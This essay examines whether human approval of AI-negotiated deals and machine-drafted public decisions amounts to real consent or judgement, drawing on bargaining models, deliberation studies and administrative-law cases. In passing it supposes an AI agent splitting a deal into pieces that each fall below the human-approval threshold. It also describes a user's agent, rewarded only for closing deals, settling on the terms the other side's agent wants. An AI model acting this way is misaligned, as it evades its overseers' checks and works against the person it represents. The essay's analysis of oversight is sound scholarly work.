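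But the tenant usually knows the main things she is agreeing to. She has seen the flat, and she knows the rent and the date she moves in. For Mara, the main terms are the money, the hours and the number of nights. If she taps "OK" without knowing about 23:00, she is more like a tenant who didn't know the rent than one who skipped the clause about window boxes, particularly as she had told her agent that the hour mattered. Courts draw a similar line when they ask whether a person who ratified a deal knew the material facts.

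A court can hold someone to a term she never authorised, so the fact that courts enforce unread contracts does little to show that Mara's approval had real consent behind it. The comparison may instead show that many ordinary contracts have less real consent behind them than we like to think.

The reply also leaves out the other people who read standard contracts. A landlord may give the same lease to hundreds of tenants. A few will read it, and one may complain to a tenants' association, a journalist or a court. If the complaint gets a bad clause removed, the tenants who never read the lease benefit too. But Mara's agent and the builder's agent wrote their deal for one street and ten nights. If she doesn't read it, there is a good chance nobody will until something goes wrong.

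## How much control does a yes-or-no vote on a finished deal give?

Someone who understands every term of a deal may still have little influence over it, because whoever writes the proposal decides what she can accept. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes how little influence voters have in local referendums on public spending. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget. If the voters reject it, they get the budget the law provides instead, called the reversion point.

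The model also fits Mara's street. Suppose the builder needs a majority of residents to agree to late work and will pay each household a fixed sum per late night, so only the number of nights is left to negotiate. Each resident has a favourite number, because a few nights bring in little money and a great many ruin her sleep. Her loss is the difference between that number and the number agreed. If her favourite is 10, then 7 nights and 13 nights each give her a loss of 3.

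A resident who must choose between a proposal of x nights and a smaller reversion point of r nights prefers whichever is nearer her favourite number. She votes yes if her favourite is at or above the midpoint, (x + r)/2, assuming she accepts when the two are equally good. The median resident is the one in the middle when residents are ordered by their favourites. If she votes yes, so does everyone who wants more nights, and the proposal passes. If her favourite is m, the largest proposal that can pass is therefore 2m − r.

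Suppose the median resident's favourite number of late nights, m, is 10. If refusal means no late nights, anything from 0 to 20 passes, and a builder who wants as many nights as possible proposes 20. That is 10 nights from her favourite, the same distance as refusal, so she gains nothing from the deal. If the builder already has the right to six nights on the same terms, refusal leaves her only 4 nights from her favourite. Only proposals from 6 to 14 then pass, and he proposes 14. Each night added to the reversion point, up to m, reduces the deal by one night.

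Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if an official can impose some tax without asking them. If refusal would leave the schools with no money, parents may approve a far larger budget than they want. Oregon school districts could levy a certain amount without a vote, based on their 1916 spending. They predict that, other things being equal, districts that spent little in 1916 would later approve larger budgets because their voters faced a worse alternative if they refused, but they had not yet tested this when they wrote.

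The vote still protects the residents by limiting the builder to twenty nights of work when he might otherwise work forty. But a veto only protects them from deals worse than the reversion point, so they may gain more from improving that point than from the vote itself. If refusal meant ten nights, the median resident would get her favourite number. If it meant fifteen, she would be worse off than with ten, because the builder would have no reason to propose fewer than fifteen.

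### Who is the proposer when two agents bargain?

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, one official writes the proposal, but two agents wrote Mara's. If her agent had pushed hard for what she wanted, the deal might have been close to her preferred outcome instead of at the limit of what she would accept. But an agent that its supplier rewards only for closing deals has no reason to prefer 10 nights to 20 if she would accept either. The builder's agent prefers 20, so they agree on 20. The two agents together therefore act as the agenda setter, even though one of them is supposed to represent Mara.

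The builder can also make the reversion point worse just by starting work before Mara answers. In the original model, the law fixes the reversion point, so the setter can't change it.

The model also assumes that the setter knows what the voters want. Suppose the builder thinks the median resident's favourite number of late nights is equally likely to be 8 or 12, and refusal means no late nights. A proposal of 16 is certain to pass. A proposal of 24 passes half the time, which gives him 12 nights on average, so he proposes 16. If her favourite is in fact 12, the result is 4 nights away from it, whereas refusal would have left her 12 away. But if his agent can find out that her favourite is 12, he proposes 24, and she is no better off than if she refused.

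### Does needing approval make a negotiator stronger?

A negotiator who needs someone else's approval may get a better deal than one who can sign alone. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with each other and with their own parliaments, parties and interest groups, and a deal has to succeed on both levels. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a win-set. A leader with a small win-set can say that he would gladly concede but could never get the concession past his parliament. The other side then has to settle for less or risk getting no deal.

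Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Meunier and her co-authors use it to explain why the European Union often succeeds in trade talks with the United States, crediting the bargaining power that the EU's institutions give its negotiators.

Mara's agent could try the same thing by telling the builder's agent that she will refuse anything above 12 nights. If the builder believes this, he may offer 12, although she would have accepted 20. The bluff fails if his agent can predict her answer, perhaps from her past approvals. If she really would refuse a thirteenth night, an accurate prediction helps her, because the builder's agent will know that her agent is telling the truth. But the builder's agent can still push her to exactly 12, a deal she would be almost as happy to refuse. Mara could make herself seem harder to please by turning down a few deals she likes, but she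 would lose those deals.

Predictions of what groups will accept can be badly wrong. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle with groups of AI agents. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. The agent groups reached full consensus about 34 percentage points more often than the human groups in the models' chat mode, and 44 points more often in their reasoning mode. A vote on building noise is a different task, but a builder who tested his offer on simulated residents could easily overestimate their willingness to agree, ask for too much and lose the vote.

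### What human institutions add to the vote

American unions commonly let their members vote on a contract their negotiators have reached. Members who reject it can send the negotiators back and, in many cases, strike. In 2024 Boeing's machinists rejected a contract with a 25 per cent pay rise over four years and went on strike. They then rejected 35 per cent before accepting 38 per cent. Romer and Rosenthal's model has only one vote, but the machinists could expect another offer, and the strike made their refusal expensive for Boeing too. Mara has no such threat if the builder can carry on until 22:00 without her agreement.

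Treaty ratification gives legislators time, a public text and hearings where they can question the negotiators. The US Senate can also attach conditions to its approval, as it did with the Panama Canal treaties in 1978. But Putnam notes that both sides have to ratify the same agreement, so neither can amend it without reopening the talks. Leaders may also avoid needing approval. *The ratification premium*, an article about whether hawkish leaders find it easier to make peace, observes that even democratic leaders can bypass constraints by cutting deals with other elites. An AI agent could do something similar by splitting a large deal into several small ones, each below the amount that requires human approval.

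Class actions are probably closest to Mara's situation, because lawyers settle claims for thousands of people who took no part in the bargaining. In American federal courts, a judge must approve any settlement that would bind the class. Class members receive notice and may object, and the parties have to disclose any side agreements. The judge holds a hearing and asks whether the settlement is fair, reasonable and adequate, and whether the lawyers represented the class properly and bargained at arm's length. The judge can approve or reject the settlement and explain what would have to change, but can't rewrite it.

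This review covers how the lawyers reached the terms, something class members could hardly investigate themselves. A judge's time would cost too much for a deal worth 2,400 euros, but an auditor could examine a sample of a supplier's deals and ask similar questions, such as whether the same company supplied both agents and whether Mara's agent gave up anything to please the other side.

### The Habermas Machine

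People can influence a machine-written text by criticising it before they approve it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, using a system called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants in groups of about five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. Software then used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. The members ranked the statements this election selected, and each wrote a criticism of the winner. The system used these criticisms to write new statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

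In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it simply because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another test with 245 people. All of them wrote criticisms, but some of the statements they then ranked came from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. The groups ranked the statements that drew on their criticisms higher, which is good evidence that the criticisms improved the text.

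The criticisms also gave people in the minority more influence. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view. That view had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statement and about 36 per cent in the revised one. In a separate test, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. But this is a weak comparison, because the mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals.

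The statements bound no one, and the machine searched for wording the group would endorse. A builder's agent could use the same method to search for the largest number of nights residents would accept. The model that predicts each person's ranking would give the agent much of what Romer and Rosenthal assume the setter knows.

Critics have also questioned what endorsement shows. In a reply in Science, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements (summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, 2025). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a common view among critics that people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them.

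Later studies suggest that many people don't change a text when doing so is optional. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, even when the users are away. Users can edit anything their agent contributes, and a weekly email shows them something it did that may need correcting. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but they had reason to check, because in one discussion 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase.

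Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it expressed their own political opinion. They changed it only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly. Readers judged the writers to be more extreme from these paragraphs than from text the writers had written themselves, an effect most writers said they would not want. Warning a new group of writers about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited. Still, many writers said the AI's paragraph expressed their opinion better than their own did, so carelessness does not explain every decision to leave it unchanged.

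### Giving the approver more than a yes or no

Offering several deals helps little if the builder chooses them all. He could offer 20, 25 and 30 nights, and the residents would be no better off than before. Suppose instead that the residents' agent can add an option, and the builder has promised to honour it if it gives him at least the 12 nights he needs to make hiring a crew worthwhile. The agent adds a 12-night option, which a majority prefers to 20 nights, and the median resident's loss falls from 10 to 2.

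The residents could also see the offers that the agents rejected. If the builder's agent had offered to accept 12 nights before the deal reached 20, residents would know that voting no might lead to 12 nights instead of none. A median resident who expects 12 votes against 20. But the builder doesn't have to repeat his earlier offer, and if residents will read the record, an agent could make terrible offers early on so that the final deal looks generous.

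The power to amend would help Mara most if the builder had to accept any change, but then he might never agree to bargain. If he can refuse her changes, an amendment is a counter-offer, and she can get only what he prefers to no deal. Two agents can bargain again in seconds, while reopening a treaty may take months. A limit of one amendment and one reply would keep the agents from bargaining forever.

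The Habermas Machine prompted everyone for a criticism, which may be why people gave one more often than they use an edit button. Mara's app could prompt her for changes before it shows the accept button. She might type "stop at 22:00", and her agent could take that to the builder's agent right away.

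## When does an official's signature make a machine's decision the institution's own?

Mara may let a friend, a lawyer or a program bargain over her evenings, because the quiet is hers to give up. But an official who grants a permit uses the city's power, and the law usually names who may use it. If the noise code gives the decision to the head of the permit office, she can't hand it to a consultant or a program unless the law allows it. Lawyers call this rule *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. The rule matters to people like the neighbour, who never chose the official but can at least find out who she is and complain to the council that appointed her.

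The head of a busy office can't do everything herself, so courts have had to work out how much of the work other people can do before the decision stops being hers.

### The one who decides must hear

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments, and knew the case only from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the order was void if the firms could prove this, because the statute required a "full hearing".

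The government argued that Congress had given the power to the whole department, so one official could hear the evidence and another could decide. Chief Justice Hughes replied that the duty is personal: "The one who decides must hear." He accepted that assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the Secretary himself appraised the evidence behind his findings. If the Secretary had told his assistant both to hear the case and to decide it, the only issue would have been whether he could delegate the decision.

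Software that sorts the builder's file and summarises it for the official resembles one of Hughes's assistants. It goes beyond that role if she signs its findings without looking at the evidence behind them. The Secretary stated in his order that he had carefully considered the entire record, but the Court refused to treat this as conclusive, since an official could then satisfy the law just by claiming to have considered the record. A line at the foot of every permit stating that an official has reviewed it should not be treated as conclusive either.

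The case came back two years later, when the evidence showed that the Secretary had done more than the firms alleged. He had sampled the testimony to get its general sense and read the firms' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument. But he had discussed the findings proposed by staff who had argued the government's side in private, then accepted most of them without giving the firms a chance to respond. The US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) that this made the order void. So an official who reads some of the record may still go wrong by adopting a draft from one side.

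This could easily happen with permit software. A program that writes its reasons from the application will mostly repeat what the builder submitted. If the builder wrote that the drilling "will cause minimal disturbance", that phrase could end up in the city's findings without anyone at the city considering whether it is true.

The Secretary then set the fees again, and the firms' lawyers questioned him in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the US Supreme Court held that he should not have been questioned about this. Justice Frankfurter compared him to a judge, and wrote that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility. The people affected by a decision can therefore rarely find out whether the official fulfilled her duty to consider the evidence.

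That protection makes less sense for the machine's part of the work. Questioning an official about her thoughts may make her less willing to use her own judgement, but reading a program's logs has no such effect on the program. A log showing that she had the file open for forty seconds is a harder case, because it reveals a good deal about whether she could have read forty pages, even though it reveals little about how she reasoned.

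*Morgan* also has a limited scope. Hughes distinguished fee-setting, which he thought resembled a trial, from ordinary administration. Many permit decisions are ordinary administration, so the neighbour could rely on the case directly only if the law gave him some kind of hearing.

### Acting in the minister's name

English law took a different approach in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The owners of a factory requisitioned during the war complained that an official had made a decision the law gave to someone more senior. Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to carry out in person, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own, without any delegation. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for choosing an official too junior to make it. *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, a digest of the case, quotes Lord Greene's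 view that courts could check only whether officials had stayed within their powers and acted in good faith, though English judges have since reviewed much more than that.

This reasoning fits software less well than it fits a junior official. The minister chooses both, and Parliament can blame him for a bad choice, but an official can notice that a case is odd, take it to her superior, and explain herself if the minister asks what happened. Counting software as the minister would make him responsible for decisions that nobody in his department had considered, and attributing those decisions to him is not evidence that anybody exercised judgement. The principle is also of limited use to a city, because English councils need a statutory power before they can delegate their decisions.

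### When an official approves an invalid act

American courts have a more detailed test for officials who approve, after the fact, what someone without valid authority did. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set it out in *Advanced Disposal Services East, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2016), a case about a union election. The Supreme Court had ruled that several appointments to the Board were invalid, so the Board had lacked enough members to act when it made Dennis Walsh a regional director. Walsh oversaw an election at Advanced Disposal, a waste company. The union won by 60 votes to 58, and the company refused to bargain with it.

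A properly constituted Board later approved Walsh's selection, and Walsh affirmed all his earlier actions in a statement that mentioned no particular decision. The court said that the person who ratifies an action must still have the power to take it, must have full knowledge of the earlier decision, and must make "a detached and considered affirmation" of it. It explained that the last two requirements are meant to stop an official from approving blindly.

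The first requirement is that officials must still be able to take an action themselves when they approve it. This comes from a 1994 Supreme Court case involving the National Rifle Association. The Federal Election Commission had filed a petition that only the Solicitor General could authorise, and he authorised it after the deadline had passed. The Court held that his approval came too late because he could no longer have filed the petition himself.

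For the last requirement, the Third Circuit relied on *Doolin*, in which an improperly appointed director had filed charges against a savings bank. His properly appointed successor reviewed the case and issued a final written decision against the bank. The successor never mentioned ratification, but he had plainly considered the merits, and his decision necessarily affirmed the charges.

The Third Circuit applied its test leniently. It found that Walsh knew everything about his earlier actions because he had carried them out himself. His blanket statement worried the judges more, but he had also filed a complaint against the company that made sense only if the election was valid. The judges also presumed that officials do their work properly unless there is evidence otherwise, and they did not count the lack of detail in Walsh's statement as such evidence.

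### What a reviewer of machine output would have to do

An official who reads a draft permit and signs it before it takes effect is making the initial decision, and *Morgan* is the closer precedent. If the software issues permits by itself and an official confirms them each Friday, she is ratifying them. But a reviewer can approve blindly in either case, so the Third Circuit's standard is useful for both.

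The requirement of continuing power would limit what the official can do for the builder. If the noise code requires a permit before work begins and the official doesn't sign until Friday, her signature covers the remaining eight nights but can't make Wednesday's and Thursday's drilling lawful.

She would find the knowledge requirement much harder to meet than Walsh did, because she didn't do the work she is approving. She needs to know the main facts about the site, which rules the program tested, and what it left out. She can seldom learn what was left out from the draft. If the neighbour wrote that he works early shifts and the program didn't use his letter, she couldn't tell from a well-written statement of reasons. She would have to look at the file as well as the draft.

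The market agencies' lawyers made a related argument in the 1938 case, that when evidence supports different conclusions, an assistant who summarises it must present both sides and leave the choice to the decider. This seems right for software. An official who reads only "noise within legal limit" is handed a conclusion, but can reach their own if the summary adds that the survey took no measurements after 22:00.

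An official's affirmation is detached and considered only if she can reach a different result. She needs the authority to refuse, the competence to spot an error, and enough time. If she gets sixty drafts in a seven-hour day, she has seven minutes for each. Even with more time, she may trust the draft too much, like the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

The presumption that officials do their work properly is also weaker here. It rests on long experience of how people in public offices behave, and there is much less experience of how they behave when a program produces finished decisions for them to sign. If an office's records show that officials sign nearly every draft within a minute, a court should count that as evidence against the presumption.

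### Was the letter a decision at all?

In Australia, a computer-generated letter reached the courts because the official who sent it had not read it. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, of which about 335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. After talking to the accountant, an official entered some information into a template, and the system produced and sent a letter stating that the office would accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid in time.

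The tax office then claimed more interest. The official testified that he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself, and that he didn't know how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He also wrongly thought he lacked the power to cancel so much interest. In 2016 the office cancelled only a small part of it. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that Pintarich regarded the letter as the decision, so he argued that the office no longer had any choice to make.

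In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed that the letter naturally read as saying the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so they found that there was no decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often.

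Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems already handle applications in bulk. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. The official had authority, the case was before him, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. In Kerr's view, such a person can't later deny having made a decision. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, and noted that the bank had also relied on the letter.

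Kerr's argument about reliance seems stronger than the majority's. Under the majority's rule, a citizen who holds a clear letter from the right office can't know whether he holds a decision, because that depends on what an official he may never have met was thinking. The office does know, and when a mistake turns out to be expensive, it can argue that no decision was made. The office then benefits from its carelessness, because it would have been bound if an official had read the letter and sent it anyway.

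The majority is right, however, that sending a letter is different from considering a request. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate whether an institution is bound from whether anyone exercised judgement. The letter could be attributed to the tax office and bind it, even though no official had decided to cancel the interest. On appeal, Pintarich tried to show that the office was bound by arguing that it had made a contract with him or had led him to rely on its promise. The judges refused to hear these arguments because he had not raised them at trial. Kerr also mentioned that the letter might have been an invalid decision, an argument the tax office had chosen not to make.

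*Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it saw too little prospect of success.

Parliament can avoid the problem by authorising machine decisions in statute. Kerr cites section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets computer programs make decisions that stand as the agency's own. In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients after a computer averaged their income, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. The government accepted this, and its Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework in late 2024. Provisions like section 66 make a program's output count as a decision, but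 a framework would also have to specify which decisions are simple enough for a program to make.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person may still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

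An institution might try to stay outside Article 22 by adding a human signature. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

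The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making the decision, the borrower would have to ask the lender how the score was produced, and the lender usually wouldn't know. SCHUFA did know, but it would not have owed the borrower the protection of Article 22.

This is almost the reverse of the majority's reasoning in the Australian case *Pintarich*, which was that there was no decision because no official had reached a conclusion. In Europe, if the human who signs contributes little, there is still a decision, made by the machine. The European approach is better for the person affected because it gives them a decision to challenge.

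The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement between banker and score can't settle the question alone, because a careful banker might agree with an accurate score nineteen times out of twenty. Cases where the rest of the file supported a different decision would be more informative, such as an applicant with a low score who had just inherited a house. If the banker refused those applicants too, the score was determining the decision.

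In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal has no effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Even then, it would not obviously change the court's ruling on scores, because a lender could still draw strongly on one.

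Article 22 may do little for Mara's neighbour in any case. It covers the processing of personal data, and the permit software may use only a company's application and a noise survey. Privacy law would then hardly treat the automated decision as being about him, even though he would lose sleep because of it.

### Arbitrators who use AI

Arbitration lies between Mara's bargain and the city's permit. The parties choose to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute, but the award binds them, and courts can set it aside on only a few grounds. The parties have usually agreed to a particular person or to a way of appointing one, so an arbitrator who hands the decision to a machine takes away something they bargained for.

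In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and signs it. Both sides have to opt in, knowing that the software will be used. Their consent removes the objection about delegation, but it doesn't show that the arbitrator really reviews the draft. If the parties agreed to a human arbitrator's judgement as well as a machine's draft, they are entitled to have the arbitrator exercise that judgement before signing.

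In April 2025, after losing an arbitration against Valve, the company that runs the Steam games store, John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He claimed in *LaPaglia v. Valve* that the arbitrator had outsourced his job to AI, which nobody had agreed to. He alleged that the arbitrator had been in a hurry to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, had told the parties about using ChatGPT to write a short article, and had issued a 29-page award fifteen days after the last brief. He also claimed that the award cited facts that were untrue or that nobody had presented at the hearing.

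Most of this is weak evidence. An experienced arbitrator can write 29 pages in fifteen days, and people hurry before holidays. LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written, but such judgements are unreliable. Facts that appear nowhere in the record are more serious. But they would be a good reason to doubt the award even if the arbitrator had invented them himself, so LaPaglia may not need to show who wrote the award. He does need to show this if he is complaining that he was promised a human's judgement and got a program's. The arbitrator is best placed to know, but courts are reluctant to question him, as with the Secretary of Agriculture.

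### The city's permit

Suppose the noise code lets the head of the permit office authorise named officials to allow late work, and requires those officials to consider residents' objections. The builder's file has forty pages, including a noise survey and the neighbour's letter. The software drafts a permit for work until 23:00 on ten nights, with a page of reasons, and an authorised official signs it.

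If she signs after glancing at the first paragraph, the right person has signed but has not met the code's requirement to consider the objection. The neighbour has a good case under *Morgan*, because the duty to consider objections gives him something like a hearing, if only in writing. He may still lose because he can't prove what she read. An office that wants its permits to deserve respect should keep a record of what she read, instead of relying on his difficulty in proving it.

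The case is harder if the official misreads the draft. Suppose the builder first applied to work until 22:00, then changed the application to 23:00 after the agents made their deal. She remembers the first application and signs believing that she is allowing work until 22:00. On the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning, she has reached no conclusion about the last hour, so the city could argue that it never permitted work then. That would favour the neighbour, but the builder would be in much the same position as Pintarich, having relied on an official document to hire a night crew. The fairest answer is probably that the permit exists and the builder may rely on it until someone sets it aside, but that the neighbour can have it set aside because nobody considered the last hour.

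The official can do better without repeating all the software's work. She could read the neighbour's letter and the noise survey before opening the draft, and write down what hour she would allow. If she finds 23:00 in the draft but wrote 22:00 herself, she has a disagreement to resolve that is much harder to ignore. The neighbour could also see the draft and have a few days to respond, which would deal with the problem that invalidated the Secretary's order in 1938.

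All this might take twenty minutes, which the office can't spend on every garden fence. The council could pass a rule that lets the software issue permits in the city's name for fences that meet fixed measurements, with an appeal to a person. That would leave the official time for the permits that keep people awake, and it would be more honest than paying her to sign hundreds of fence permits unread.

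## What reasons does an institution owe, and to whom?

Suppose the official reads the whole file, decides for herself that the builder may work until 23:00, and signs the permit. The neighbour can still ask why he should lose ten hours of quiet. The city has to work out what kind of answer it owes him and whether it owes one to anyone else.

### From power to explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defends a publicity requirement, which holds that power is legitimate only if competent members of the community can tell that it is. He starts by defining power as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same in return. The city has this kind of power over the neighbour because it can keep him awake and he can't do the same to it.

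Power like this limits people's freedom and places some above others, even when those who hold it use it well. Lazar therefore thinks good results seldom make such power permissible on their own. The powerful must also use it in the right way, which is procedural legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls authority. A permit office uses its power in the right way if it stays within its remit, applies rules that people could know in advance, treats like cases alike, lets people answer the evidence against them, and faces consequences when it fails to do so. Its authority comes from the people it governs, usually through elections.

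Lazar argues that legitimacy and authority both depend on publicity. Residents can't hold the office to its rules if they can't find out whether it followed them. Equality also consists partly in how people understand their relations with one another, so residents who can't tell whether the city treats them as equals don't enjoy equality. For authority, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people picked, and keeps no record. A constable who orders a resident to pick up some litter can't prove that she is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. Nobody could ever check her claim, whereas a resident could check the claim of a police officer who left her badge at home by ringing the station. This difference is a reply to the objection that the constable, like the officer, has authority and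 merely lacks proof.

To tell whether power is legitimate, people need to know how a decision came about and who made it, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions. A justification can't provide this information, because it could be just as sound if the official had decided by tossing a coin.

Lazar thinks the city owes its explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the people a decision affects. The city doesn't have to explain every permit to everyone, but it must be able to do so on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. A resident across the city who will never hear the drill can therefore demand to know how the office decides. That seems right, but the neighbour has a more urgent claim, because he needs the explanation to decide whether to appeal.

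Explanations can also reveal that someone has changed the law without authority. If the noise code forbids "unreasonable disturbance" and a contractor programmed the software to count anything above 55 decibels as unreasonable, the contractor has written part of the law. Lazar wants an audit trail that traces each decision back to someone entitled to make it, which would expose this. He also wants explanations to show what evidence a system used and whether slightly different evidence would have reversed the result. If one more decibel in the noise survey would have led the software to recommend refusal, the official should know that the case was close.

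Some critics reply that humans can't really explain their decisions either. Lazar answers that an office can show which rules and evidence it used without examining anyone's private motives. This answer works less well for a program that writes its reasons after producing a draft, since those reasons may not match how it produced the draft.

### Reasons about this case

Suppose the software learned from past permits and recommends approval because the builder's application resembles others that drew few complaints. This is a reason of a sort, but it is based on what happened on other streets. If people there stayed silent because they didn't know how to complain, the program would treat their silence as evidence that the neighbour will sleep well. The reason also has no connection to anything the council decided. The council passed the noise code to protect people's sleep. Residents can tell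 whether the office is carrying out the code only if the office explains how it applies to facts such as how loud the drill is and how close it is to a bedroom.

Rules generalise too. A 22:00 limit applies to a night-shift worker as if he slept at night. But the council chose that generalisation in public, and anyone can read it. A program may instead rely on patterns it finds in ten thousand old files, which nobody chose and perhaps nobody can put into words.

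The neighbour must also be able to obtain the reasons and understand them. A supplier may keep its model secret, and if even its engineers can't interpret the model, access to it won't help him much. Opaque software can still be acceptable for some tasks. Nobody asks an official how she recognised a number plate in a photograph, so little is lost if a program reads it instead. A city might also give public reasons for adopting an opaque tool, provided that people decide appeals and give reasons for their rulings.

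### Reasons that everyone could accept

An older view is that the state owes people reasons they could accept. The philosopher John Rawls assumed that reasonable people will always disagree about religion and morality. He concluded that a society's basic rules are legitimate only if officials can defend them with public reasons, which all reasonable citizens could accept. By this standard, the city could limit late work because people need sleep, but not because God commands rest.

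Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that Rawls meant this standard for constitutional basics, and doubt that it can settle detailed questions. Their example is software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Its designers have to choose between detaining more people who wouldn't reoffend and releasing more who would, and reasonable people disagree about which is worse.

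The same is true of late drilling. Everyone can accept that sleep matters and that a shorter project spares residents some noise, but these reasons don't determine whether ten nights of drilling until 23:00 are better than three more weeks of daytime drilling. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over such choices. Public reason can exclude some grounds for the permit, but someone the residents elected still has to decide how late drilling can run, or at least set the policy behind that decision.

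### Can power be legitimate if nobody can tell?

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that a government can be legitimate or illegitimate even if people of average abilities have no feasible way of finding out. He imagines a conscript whose country is fighting a just war for reasons only its leaders know. Brinkmann finds it troubling to make the conscript fight, but denies that legitimacy always depends on what people can know.

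One of his arguments is that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and people sometimes can't recognise extreme injustice. Some members of past slave societies, for instance, could not have seen that their society was unjust. He also argues that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the institutions they live under. Those institutions influence what people can see, so if legitimacy depended on that, an institution might escape criticism by keeping people ignorant.

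The example of slavery is a weaker objection to Lazar's view than it first seems. It shows that people can mistake illegitimate power for legitimate power, which is compatible with the publicity requirement that power is legitimate only if people can tell that it is. But if hidden injustice is always possible, perhaps nobody can be sure that any government is legitimate, and then no government would meet the requirement. Lazar can avoid this by applying the requirement only to procedure and authority, which he separates from the justice of the result. A resident may not be able to tell whether the noise code is deeply unjust, but can find out who passed it and whether the office followed it. However, publicity would then no longer assure residents that a decision is just.

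Brinkmann's view also has a drawback. If a permit can be legitimate even when the neighbour has no way of knowing that it is, he has to guess whether to put up with the noise or fight it. A government at war may have good reason to leave Anthony guessing, but a permit office rarely does.

Brinkmann notes that instrumentalism, which judges arrangements of power by their results, is easier to defend if legitimacy needn't be visible. An instrumentalist values hearings and reasons only if they lead to better decisions. On this view, the city should use opaque software if it makes better decisions, just as a patient might prefer the most effective drug even if nobody knows why it works.

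Lazar replies that researchers can test a drug in trials, and patients can usually trust their doctors because both want the same thing. Late-work permits are different because people disagree about what a correct permit would be, and what suits the builder may harm the neighbour. Stone and Mittelstadt add that making good decisions doesn't entitle anyone to make them for others.

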